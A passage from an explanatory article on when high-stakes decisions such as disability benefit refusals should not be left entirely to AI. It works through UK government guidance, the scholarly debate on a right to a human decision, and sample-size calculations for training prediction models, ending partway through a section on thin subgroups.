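# Which high-stakes decisions should not be left entirely to AI, and how much training data such decisions need

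## What does it mean to leave a high-stakes decision entirely to AI?

Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make a decision about a person or an event without a human deciding. Banks use it to grant loans, employers to screen job applications, and public agencies to process claims. Some systems follow rules written by people. Others use artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists speed and consistency among the benefits of automated decision-making.

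Some decisions change a person's life, such as refusing a disability benefit, ending a job, denying a treatment, or firing a weapon at someone. Official guidance gives three reasons not to leave such a decision to an AI system alone: a mistake would have grave consequences, the system had too few examples to learn from, or the task needs an accuracy that the system cannot reach or that nobody can show it reaches.

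Suppose an agency that pays a disability benefit has records of 50,000 past claims, each with the forms, the medical evidence and the decision that staff reached. In 200 of them, the claimant has the same rare condition. The agency has a backlog and wants software to deal with new claims, and it must decide how much of the work to hand over.

### Where the person stands

A fully automated decision is a decision about a case that takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Most of the difficulty sits in the word "meaningful". It calls for a reviewer who has the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome, and who does in fact consider the case. An officer who clicks "confirm" on 300 refusals before lunch does not meet that description. The UK's rules for law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in their amended form, use almost the same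 test: "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". (How regulators and courts apply such tests is a legal matter with its own complications.)

Decision support, by contrast, leaves the decision to a person. At the agency, the software might pull the relevant passages out of a medical report and suggest an answer, but an officer would then read the file and decide. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* classes "helping staff assess applications or cases" as decision support and says AI should support human judgement, not replace it.

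Automatic sorting is harder to classify. Suppose the agency's software only sorts claims into two queues, and officers work through the promising queue first and never reach the other. The people in the second queue get no benefit, even though no one has refused their claims. The ICO gives the example of a hospital system that predicts how urgent each incoming patient is and orders them accordingly. If no person is meaningfully involved, the ordering is an automated decision. *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening and candidate ranking "a textbook example" of the same thing.

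The Scottish guidance, by contrast, lists "prioritising workloads" as decision support. Both classifications can be right, depending on how the order affects the people being sorted. Sorting only organises the work if every claim still gets a proper reading in time, but it is itself the decision for people whose claims are read too late or not at all. The ICO warns that organisations that misidentify the real decision will also look for the human reviewer at the wrong point.

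A third arrangement lets the software decide and the person appeal. The agency's software refuses a claim, and an officer looks at the file only if the claimant objects. The decision is still fully automated, even though it can be appealed. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, tells employers in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. When review comes only on appeal, claimants go without the money until they win, and those who don't appeal never have their file read by a human. The ICO notes that people in precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision, and most of a disability-benefit agency's claimants belong to these groups.

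In practice, organisations do not keep these arrangements clearly separate. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft that accompanies its guidance, reports evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a statement that "a human is in the loop" unless they know what the human does.

### What makes the stakes high

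A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. How severe the effect is depends on the person as well as the decision. Losing the same weekly sum might annoy one claimant but lead to another's eviction. The ICO similarly notes that a use of personal information can significantly affect children even when it would not significantly affect adults.

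It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A death is permanent, whereas an agency that wrongly refused a benefit can pay the arrears, though it cannot give back the flat that the claimant lost in the meantime.

Automation can also make one mistake affect many more claims. If an officer misunderstands the rare condition, she gets the claims she handles wrong, but her colleagues may get theirs right. Software with the same mistake gets every such claim wrong, in every office. The ICO gives out-of-date data as an example of an error that can scale quickly in this way.

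The last consideration is how easily people can notice and correct an error. A claimant whose benefit stops knows that it has stopped and has a reason to complain. When a screening tool rejects a job applicant, neither the applicant nor the employer usually learns whether the rejection was a mistake, because the employer never sees how the applicant would have done the work. These errors don't appear in the records, so the system can look better than it is for years. A moderately harmful decision whose mistakes stay hidden may therefore deserve more caution than a more harmful one whose mistakes are noticed immediately.

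### Rules, predictions and language models

A decision can be fully automated without AI. The ICO says that the systems need not involve complex algorithms. If the agency's software refuses anyone whose savings exceed a limit, it applies a fixed rule that a person wrote and a lawyer can read. The rule needs no training data. When a decision is wrong, either the rule was bad or the software was given incorrect facts.

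A predictive model instead learns its rule from past examples. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), a handbook for civil servants, describes the usual method. Each example comes with a label, meaning the correct answer, and the model adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels well. At the agency, the examples are old claims and the labels are their outcomes. Given a new claim, the model produces a score, say 0.83, for how likely it is that the claim fails to qualify. The Playbook calls this kind of output about an individual a "statistically informed guess". To turn scores into decisions, people at the agency have to choose a cut-off above which the software refuses a claim. That choice is a policy, even if they never revisit it.

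Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text. In the Playbook's simplified account, such a model weighs possible responses to a prompt and picks the most likely one. The agency could use a language model without training one itself. It would give the model the claimant's letter, the doctor's report and the eligibility criteria, and ask for a decision. It might then use its 50,000 claims only to check the answers. Thin data would still be a concern, because the rare condition may hardly appear in the text that the supplier used, which the agency probably cannot inspect. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) therefore tells public bodies to consider asking suppliers what data a model learned from, whether those data are representative enough, and how accurate the system is.

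An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can also take actions. The UK Government describes agents as working with "minimal human intervention". An agent at the benefit agency might request a missing report, enter the refusal and stop the payment in a single run. This makes it harder to decide where to put a human reviewer than with a predictive model, where the obvious place is between the score and the letter. An agent makes many small choices along the way, and an early one, such as which report to request, may be what leads to the refusal.

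### Three kinds of data and two kinds of error

Training data are the past examples or text from which a model learned. Test data are examples that the developers hold back to measure how well the model does on new cases. The two need to be separate because a model can do very well on examples it has in effect memorised. If the agency held back one claim in five, it would have 10,000 claims for testing, about 40 of them involving the rare condition.

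Case data are the information the system has about the particular person. They are easy to confuse with training data because people describe a shortage of either as "not enough data", but the two shortages need different remedies. If a claimant's file is missing a letter from her clinic, training the model on another million old claims will not help her, and someone has to ask for the letter. If her file is complete but the training data included only a handful of cases of her condition, the model may still give a poor answer.

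Suppose the agency sets its model to flag claims that do not qualify. A false positive is then an entitled person whose claim the model flags and the agency refuses. A false negative is a person without entitlement whose claim the model misses and the agency pays. The first error harms a disabled person, and the second costs public money. Lowering the cut-off to catch more unqualified claims will generally produce more wrongful refusals. A single overall accuracy figure counts both errors as if they were equally serious.

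### The UK government's lists of uses to avoid

The three grounds appear close together in the UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (His Majesty's Government) of January 2024. It covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, and listed six kinds of use to avoid. The government has since withdrawn it in favour of the Playbook of February 2025, which covers all kinds of AI and lists only two kinds of use to avoid.

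| Use to avoid in 2024 | Treatment in the 2025 Playbook |
|---|---|
| Fully automated decision-making | Still on the list, with softer wording |
| High-risk or high-impact applications | Still on the list, nearly unchanged |
| Low-latency applications (where the answer must come extremely fast) | Not on the list |
| High-accuracy results | A general limitation of AI |
| High-explainability contexts | A general limitation of AI |
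| Limited-data contexts | A general limitation of AI |

In its 2024 document, the UK Government said that generative AI alone should not make significant decisions, such as those about someone's health or safety. One reason it gave for caution was that generative AI "is optimised for plausibility rather than accuracy", so officials should not rely on it as a sole source of truth without further measures. Another was that systems with limited training data, for example in specialist legal or medical areas, "may produce skewed or inaccurate results".

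A year later the corresponding entry tells officials to "be cautious about any use case involving significant decisions". That advice is odd because the list is introduced as inappropriate uses that the public sector should avoid. Other parts of the Playbook are stricter. One principle calls for humans to validate any high-risk decision that AI influences, and the section on human oversight allows AI only to support a human decision maker where a person's legal status or rights are at issue. However, that section cites Article 22 of the UK's general data protection law, which Parliament has since changed, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains. Officials could use the Playbook to justify either automating a decision or refusing to.

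The demotion of data and accuracy was probably a smaller retreat than it looks. The 2024 entries described generative models, which need huge amounts of text. The Playbook also has to cover simpler methods that, as it says, can work with less data, and a flat warning against limited-data contexts would have ruled out some sensible small models. It still says that insufficient data can leave a model unable to generalise, and that 100% accuracy under all conditions is difficult to achieve. But it now treats these as general limitations for a project team to manage, whereas their place on the 2024 list of uses to avoid made them reasons to stop.

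No later edition had replaced the Playbook by August 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* mentioned an update planned for April 2026, but only to the section on buying AI. Related guidance calls, if anything, for more human control. A short set of UK Government principles, in a copy archived in July 2026, states that humans "must validate all high-risk decisions influenced by AI". The College of Policing's *Considerations for deciding when and where to use artificial intelligence (AI)* also refers police forces to the 2025 list for examples of inappropriate use.

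These guidance documents offer little argument for their lists, and they contain no numbers. An older guide, the UK Government's *Assessing if artificial intelligence is the right solution*, advised teams to consider whether they had "a large quantity of data for the model to learn from", but that would not help the benefit agency judge whether 50,000 claims are plenty or 200 are too few.

### A presumption that evidence can rebut

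None of the three grounds amounts to a ban. The claim to examine is that nobody should leave a high-stakes decision entirely to AI without justification. This is a presumption that a person decides unless someone produces good enough evidence that the machine may. The 2024 list can be read the same way, since it described uses as "not yet appropriate" given the "current limitations" of the technology. In the same document, the UK Government told officials to expect those limitations to change quickly.

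Under a presumption against automation, an agency that wants to automate must show that its system is fit for the decision, and a claimant does not have to prove that it is unfit. This seems right, since the agency has the claims, the software and the test results, while the claimant has only a letter. But officers also make mistakes, and people in the backlog wait for money they need while the agency gathers its evidence. Someone who thinks the officers are slow and careless will want the presumption to be weak.

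What would count as good enough depends on the reason for not leaving the decision entirely to AI. If there is too little training data, the agency needs more examples or proof that the model performs well enough without them. If the model's accuracy is in doubt, the agency needs to test it. Serious consequences are the hardest of the three to address, because more data doesn't make a refusal less serious for the person refused, although the agency can make a wrong refusal easier to reverse.

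The evidence may also justify automating some claims but not others. The agency might show that its model does well on the 49,800 ordinary claims but have almost no evidence of how it does on the 200 that involve a rare condition. It could then let the software decide the ordinary claims and use deferral for the rest, which means passing them to a person to decide. That only works if the software can recognize the claims that involve the rare condition, and a patient may well apply before any doctor has diagnosed it.

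## Why might a person be needed even if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose the benefit agency tests its model thoroughly and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the officers do, on both the rare condition and ordinary claims. Thin data and poor accuracy are then no longer reasons to keep an officer in charge, which leaves only the seriousness of the decision. Many people feel that this is reason enough, but they need an argument for it, because some claimants whom the model would have paid will lose their benefit when an officer makes a mistake.

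### The case for automation

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites evidence that the outcomes of American disability claims vary markedly from one official to the next. Behavioural scientists call this inconsistency noise. The economist Mullainathan describes two forms of it in the criminal courts. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. Noise means that the outcome of a benefit claim depends partly on chance. If one official refuses 30% of claims and another would refuse 50% of the same claims, the outcome of at least one claim in five depends on which official decides it.

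Sentencing in American federal courts allows a rough comparison between rules and human discretion. Until 2005, judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which the law professor Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, calls a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court then gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities rose too. Huq concedes that whether a disparity is a flaw depends on why a society punishes, but he doubts that the judges were using their freedom to match sentences more closely to offenders.

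The best-known evidence that a machine could do better concerns bail, the decision whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released. Comparing the model with the judges was hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done at home. The researchers got around this by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in every 100 and a strict judge releases 80. Because the outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all on record, the researchers could let the model pick the ten riskiest, treat those ten as jailed, and check whether the remaining 80 returned to court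 more often than the 80 the strict judge released.

In the study's simulations, a court that followed the model could jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime, or cut crime by up to about a quarter while jailing as many people as before. "Crime" here chiefly means missing a court date, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. The judges had been releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Anyone who insists on a human judge has to explain why that is worth jailing many people who could otherwise be at home.

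Coglianese and Lai add that machine learning could help environmental regulators' inspections find up to 600% more violators of water-pollution rules. They also argue that correcting an error in a shared system may be easier than retraining a large number of officials, and that automation reduces delay. Their summary of the argument, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), mentions a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns at the US tax authority.

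Their central point is about what to compare. Critics call algorithms opaque, biased and unaccountable, but a tired official with unconscious prejudices is all of those things too, and she can't print out her reasoning. The question, as the same two scholars put it in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), is "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". An agency should therefore set the machine beside the office it actually has. They don't conclude that agencies should automate everything. They require a goal that someone can state precisely, relevant and up-to-date data, and proof of an improvement over current practice.​

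Comparing the machine's accuracy with a person's is the right test when the decision is a prediction whose outcome later becomes known. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the claim that people decide badly and machines can decide better the "Awful Human Argument", and find it far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. Even in the bail study, the comparison is limited, because the study was a simulation and a judge may care about things that the model did not predict, such as violence or racial inequity. For disability claims, the agency's labels are its officers' old decisions, so a model that matched them perfectly would copy the officers' mistakes. To show that the model is more accurate than the officers, the agency needs better answers to check against, such as a sample of claims that a panel has carefully decided again.

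Suppose it has done that, and the model wins.

### Facts that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can deliver individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A predictive model can't do this because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that using predictive algorithms in courts conflicts with the law's commitment to careful evaluation of the individual.

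A claimant with the rare condition might be able to walk to the shops on most days but lose her sight for several hours, without warning, about once a month. On the form, she has to say what she can do on most days. An officer who reads her covering letter might realise that she can't safely go out alone at all.

Huq, the main sceptic about a right to a human decision, replies that people generalise too, and that the officer's good sense comes from the claimants she has met before. He adds that a model can use individual details if someone records them. Much of the law also consists of closed rules. If savings above a limit disqualify a claimant, her reason for saving the money makes no difference. If the data leave out something relevant, Huq would rather add it for everyone than help only the few people who complain.

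That last reply works for a fact that keeps coming up, but not for one that appears once in 50,000 claims, because nobody would think to add a field for it and a model could hardly learn what it meant from a single example. However, language models weaken Binns's argument in a different way. They can read the covering letter and may well notice the blindness, even though the form has no box for it. Whether they give it the right weight is a question of accuracy, and this is hard to test because the test data will contain few such facts and hardly any two alike.

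Strictly defined, individual justice therefore requires a person. But officers who follow manuals and past decisions don't provide it in that sense either. The claimant needs a decision-maker who can depart from the usual pattern. She would have one if she could reach an officer before the refusal takes effect, and officers wouldn't have to read every other claimant's file. This works only if she knows that the attacks matter, and nothing on the form indicated that they do.

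Decisions that blame someone for a past act are different, as Huq partly accepts. He imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, only the friend has reason to suspect that something went wrong, because only her belief depended on the screen's actual color. An agency that accuses a claimant of fraud because nine in ten people with her profile commit it is in the owner's position. It would have accused her whether or not she was honest, so the accusation gives nobody a reason to be honest. Such a decision calls for evidence about her in particular. That doesn't mean a person must weigh the evidence, and Huq points out that a machine could have it too.

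### Reasons and a hearing

In American law, due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Coglianese and Lai cite Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008) on the question of whether this guarantee requires a human decision. They write that due process typically calls for an official who will listen and act as a neutral arbiter, but they find no intrinsic barrier to automation in current American law. The moral question is whether the listener has to be a person.

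Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because of an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The system had flagged her by mistake, but nobody discovered this until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq opposes a general right to appeal a machine's refusal to a person because of who would use it. He expects appeals to come from people with time, education and money as much as from people with good grounds. Some will lie, and the reviewer can't easily tell which. She will therefore reverse some correct refusals along with the wrong ones, and may add more errors than she removes. How well reviewers do in practice is a separate empirical question. Huq also considers a narrower right, in which only people who miss the cut-off by a small margin could appeal, and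 rejects it for similar reasons. He would spend the money on auditing the system instead.

The disagreement is partly about what the state owes Taylor. Huq counts errors across the whole caseload, and says the question that matters is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it got her case wrong. Someone who thinks the state owes each person an answer to her own objection won't accept high average accuracy as a substitute. Even if the background checks were right 98 times in 100, Taylor still wouldn't know whether the flag on her own file was correct.

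Even on that view, she may not need a human decision, because her problem was with the case data. A letter sent before the refusal, showing her what the system had found and inviting her to dispute it, might have been enough. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a similar individual right, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for systems as a whole. Such a right does little good if the same model then reviews the same file and produces the same result. Someone or something independent has to consider the objection, and at present a person is the obvious choice.

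Explanation and human involvement also don't always go together. Huq observes that states often act without giving reasons, and that the people who design an algorithm build reasons into it beforehand. This is convincing for a rule such as a savings limit, which a claimant can read and argue with, but less so for a score of 0.83, because "your claim resembles others that failed" gives her nothing to answer.

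But a human signature doesn't guarantee a real reason either. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for generative AI to analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment claims and recommend a ruling. A human referee would review each recommendation and, if she agreed, sign and issue the ruling. The plan aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. If the five minutes include the referee's review, she could hardly work through the transcript, and the claimant would receive reasons that no person reached by thinking about the case. A rule the claimant could read would explain the decision better, even if no official were involved.

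### Someone answerable for the result

The software at the benefit agency cannot be held responsible, because nobody can dismiss it, sue it or question it in front of a committee, but that doesn't mean a person must decide each claim. A minister already answers for thousands of refusals that she never saw, and she could answer for the software's refusals too. She would need records of what it did and the power to stop it, and she could not be allowed to blame the supplier. Coglianese and Lai suggest that automation might even increase accountability, because a learning algorithm needs a mathematically precise objective, which outsiders could then inspect and dispute. That helps only if outsiders can see the objective and it matches what the agency is supposed to do.

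Requiring a person can also limit how often the state acts. Huq notes that fully automating a power makes it easier to use, so officials will probably use it more. If an officer has to sign every fraud accusation, the agency can make only as many accusations as its officers have time for. Huq applies the point to armed drones, where keeping a human role might prevent a rapid increase in killing. The argument holds even if the machine makes no mistakes, since a perfectly accurate weapon would still make killing easier. But it applies only to powers that people want the state to use sparingly, and not to granting disability benefits, where extra work for officials helps nobody.

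### Mercy and discretion

Suppose the agency has overpaid a claimant. It may demand the money back, but the law lets it write off the debt in cases of hardship. She owes the money and is asking the agency to write it off.

Huq thinks that a hope for mercy is a poor foundation for a right because, by definition, nobody has a claim to mercy. This seems too quick, because although the claimant has no right to have her debt written off, she may well have a right to have the agency consider it, since the law created the power for people in her position. The agency could train a model on past write-offs, and it might predict very well what officers would have done, but relying on it would turn a power to make exceptions into another rule.

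Elsewhere Huq concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He says that machine decisions are "not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components", and he doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. He explains that developers have to specify the goal of such a tool completely, whereas a person can work with a goal that the law has left partly open, and the law can develop as she does so. Part of this now looks dated, because language models can discuss hardship at length without anyone defining it for them. But that ability doesn't give them the standing to decide how much hardship a society should forgive. If two careful officers disagree about that, there may be no correct answer to test the machine against, and then calling it more accurate has no clear meaning.

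### Dignity

The claim that machine decisions are degrading is probably the most widely felt of these arguments and the hardest to define. One version comes from Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Huq cites a 2006 German Constitutional Court judgment that relied on human dignity to strike down a law allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court objected to treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights. On that view, greater accuracy would not have made the law acceptable. But the objection would have applied equally to a human pilot, because it was to the act itself.

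Huq makes the opposite argument for ordinary decisions. A claimant who goes before an official has to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who may dislike her and may rush her through in a few minutes. She might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. Some claimants surely would, particularly those with embarrassing conditions, but others would feel that an agency that gave them a machine didn't think they were worth anyone's time.

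People prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them, according to Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*. Acting on that preference can lead to worse decisions. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to human choices with a far lower hit rate. He suspects that the wish for a human decision is little more than an aesthetic preference that the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, also says the preference may fade in time. But preferences have some influence on which rights a society recognises. Shany (2023), who examines how advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights, lists broad political support among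 the criteria, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

Dignity is therefore a better reason to give people a choice than to require a human decision for everyone. The agency could let each claimant ask for an officer to decide, even if that meant a longer wait, but the wait would have to be short enough that poor claimants could still choose it.

### When one model decides everywhere

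The arguments so far concern one person facing one decision, but Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider a person who faces the same system repeatedly. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern by itself. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason makes a mistake, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. Arbitrariness becomes a moral concern when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because they can then all reject the applicant for the same silly reason.

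An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread among people. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. The employers could use ten recruiters whose mistakes are unrelated, or they could share one model that makes the same mistakes at every employer.

| | Ten independent recruiters | One shared model |
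|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants never wrongly rejected | About 349 | 900 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | Almost certainly none | 100 |

The error rate is 10% in both cases. With independent recruiters, most applicants are wrongly rejected once or twice and find work somewhere. The shared model wrongly rejects far fewer people, but it shuts 100 of them out of the whole trade. It would still shut out 50 if its error rate were half the recruiters', so a more accurate model can still do this kind of harm.

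Real recruiters are not independent. They went to similar schools and often share the same prejudices, so a minority applicant may be rejected ten times for the same reason without any software. The gap between using recruiters and using software is therefore smaller in practice, though researchers would have to measure how much smaller.

People claiming benefits already have only one agency to apply to. But a claimant who reapplies after an officer's mistake may get a different officer, whereas a model will treat an unchanged claim the same way each time. Coglianese and Lai count this uniformity as a virtue, and it does make an error easier to correct once somebody has found it. But when two officers decide similar claims differently, their manager can see that one of them may be wrong, and a single model's errors are harder to find because it doesn't produce such disagreements.

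None of this strictly requires people. Separate models trained on separate data, or a second route for applicants the first system rejects, might provide the same variety. Buying from two suppliers may not be enough, because both may have used the same data.

### What would be left if the machine made no mistakes

These arguments can be separated by imagining a model that always reaches the result the law requires. It would have detected the sudden blindness and the false flag against Catherine Taylor, and it would have no errors to repeat across employers. Those concerns are serious, but they depend on evidence about how a particular system performs, including on unusual people, and whether its mistakes fall on the same people each time.

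Even if the machine were more accurate, a person would still have to decide on the hardship write-off, and on any case where the law deliberately leaves open how much competing considerations should count. Until someone with the authority to decide has done so, there is no required result for the model to reach. The same is true of the agency's choice of a cut-off. For lethal force, the argument that killing should not become easy would still apply, and many people would add that somebody ought to take responsibility for each death. This last claim is more a moral conviction than a demonstrated fact, but better accuracy gives no reason to abandon it.

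An ordinary refusal, in which the agency applies settled criteria to known facts, is not on this list. The claimant should have an explanation she can respond to, an independent hearing of her objection before she loses the money, and an official accountable for the system. But the case for having an officer decide every claim depends on evidence. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry performance standards. He also says that a machine decision is inappropriate where there is too little historical data. The agency has only 200 past claims involving the rare condition.

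## When is there too little training data for a decision?

Whether the agency's 200 claims are enough depends on what the model has to learn from them. If everyone with the rare condition qualified for the benefit, a few dozen claims would make that fairly clear. If some qualify and others don't, for reasons that depend on thirty boxes on a form, 200 claims may not reveal the pattern. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the outcome is, how many factors the model weighs, and how much those factors reveal about the outcome. No single minimum could suit every decision, and the EU's AI Act, which requires sufficiently representative data in high-risk systems, doesn't set one.

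### Working out a minimum

Medical statisticians have worked on this question for years because doctors use models to predict who will fall ill or relapse. Their old rule of thumb, ten events per variable, called for data on ten people who had the outcome for each factor in the model. A model with 20 factors would need 200 such people. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, say the rule has no rationale, because it rests mostly on simulations that studied a different question. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, calculated that one model for blood clots needed at least 23 people with the outcome per factor.

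Riley's group instead proposed a method based on limiting overfitting, which happens when a model learns coincidences in its training data. Suppose the agency uses logistic regression, a standard technique that gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. If the agency has few claims to train the model on, chance patterns will make some of the weights too large. The model's scores on new claims will then be too extreme, perhaps 0.95 where 0.85 would be right. Statisticians can correct this by multiplying all the weights by a shrinkage factor, S, which is less than 1. If S is 0.9, the weights were about 10% too large. The method requires enough cases that S would be at least 0.9.

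Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, give the calculation for a yes-or-no outcome:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of cases, P is the number of weights the model must estimate, and ln is the natural logarithm. R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how well the factors predict the outcome, adjusted because overfitting inflates it.

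The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better the model fits its training cases than a model that gives everyone the same probability. A factor that is pure noise still raises this statistic by about 1 on average, so 20 useless factors would raise it by about 20. To estimate S, the method divides P, the number of weights, by the statistic and subtracts the result from 1. A model with 20 weights therefore needs a statistic of 200 for S to be 0.9, which means chance accounts for only a tenth of the improvement. If R² is 0.1, each claim adds about 0.118 to the statistic, so the agency would need about 1,700 claims (200 divided by 0.118).

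A change in any of the inputs makes a large difference:

- If the factors reveal half as much, so that R² is 0.05, the agency needs about 3,500 claims. If they reveal twice as much, it needs about 800.
- If the agency tolerates only 5% overfitting instead of 10%, it needs about 3,600.
- If its analysts try 100 factors and keep the best 20, P is 100 and the agency needs about 8,500, because the method counts every factor they considered.

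P can also be larger than the number of questions on the form. A question with three possible answers takes two weights.

The rarity of the outcome affects the result through the Cox-Snell R², which can't reach 1. Its maximum falls from 0.75 when half of all cases have the outcome to about 0.11 when one in a hundred does. Researchers with no earlier study to go on often assume that their model will reach 15% of the maximum. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, the plan for a study of depression, used this assumption because no earlier study of relapse had reported R². The table applies the same assumption to a model with 20 weights.

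| Share of cases with the outcome | Cases needed | Of which have the outcome | Events per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1,500 | About 750 | 37 |
| 20% | About 1,800 | About 360 | 18 |
| 5% | About 3,600 | About 180 | 9 |
| 1% | About 11,200 | About 110 | 6 |

These figures agree with *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, in which simulated models with ten factors needed 749 people when half had the outcome and 898 when a fifth did. The last column shows that ten events per variable is a bad rule because it gives a sample that is too small when the outcome is common and too large when it is very rare.

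The full method adds two more criteria, and the minimum sample size is the largest of the three results. One limits the gap between the model's apparent and real fit, and the other ensures that the overall rate of the outcome is known to within five percentage points. Dhiman and colleagues give an example with 19 weights, an outcome in 18.5% of people and an unusually high R² of 0.356. The three criteria require 378, 488 and 232 people, so the study needs at least 488.

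Decisions with more than two possible results need more data. If the agency can refuse a claim, pay a lower rate or pay a higher rate, Pate and colleagues would repeat the calculation for each pair of results and take the largest total. If only 30% of claims are paid at either rate, the agency would need about 5,700 claims to get the 1,700 needed to tell the two rates apart.

The formula is only approximate. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), one of whom helped invent it, simulated thousands of situations in which they could calculate the right amount of shrinkage, in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*. The formula's estimate of S was often poor. It usually understated overfitting in models that separate the two outcomes well, so the formula gives too small a sample size for them, and it gives too large a one for models that separate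 the outcomes badly. When they used the formula to aim for 0.9, the average result missed by about 0.04, compared with about 0.004 for sample sizes found by simulation. An error of 0.04 matters to a team choosing between 1,700 and 2,000 cases, but a team with 200 still has too few. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025) have also proposed a broader method in *A general sample size framework*.

These calculations are for regression. Other kinds of machine learning can pick up more complicated patterns, and *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* says that they typically need larger datasets as a result. How much larger is unclear. In March 2026, *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* still said the field had no established method for calculating sample sizes for these models. An agency that buys a more complicated model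 can treat the regression figure as a minimum.

### How often published models fall short

Dhiman and colleagues checked 119 medical models published in July 2020. Only nine of the studies justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate a minimum sample size for 94 of them, and 69 of those (73%) had used too few people. The median minimum was 971 people, and the median shortfall was 387.

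In the reported results, models with too little data did almost as well as models with enough. A common measure is the c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.84 for models with enough data and 0.83 for those with too little. For 21 of the 94, the reviewers had only a figure from the data the model had learned from, which tends to be too high. An inflated figure also lowers the calculated minimum amount of data, so the true shortfall may be larger. Someone at the benefit agency who compared two suppliers' headline scores could easily miss that one of them had a quarter of the data it needed.

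Newer reviews suggest that machine learning studies still often use too little data. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, by Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, examined cancer models published in December 2022 and found that few of the studies justified their sample sizes, which were often below the minimum even for regression. A January 2025 review, *Machine Learning for the Early Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia*, covered 71 models for a complication of bleeding around the brain and found that most had too few cases per factor. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models* found that researchers predicting the height or weight of children and unborn babies also rarely considered sample size.

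All of this evidence is medical, and most of these models were probably never used to make decisions about patients. It therefore does not show that three-quarters of the models agencies use were trained on too little data. But medicine has published formulas, free software and reporting standards for checking whether a model has enough training data, so there is little reason to expect benefit offices to do better.

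### A large total can hide a thin subgroup

After setting aside a fifth of its records for testing, the agency has 40,000 claims left for training. That is a lot of data by the usual standards, and enough for a model with about 470 weights if R² is 0.1.

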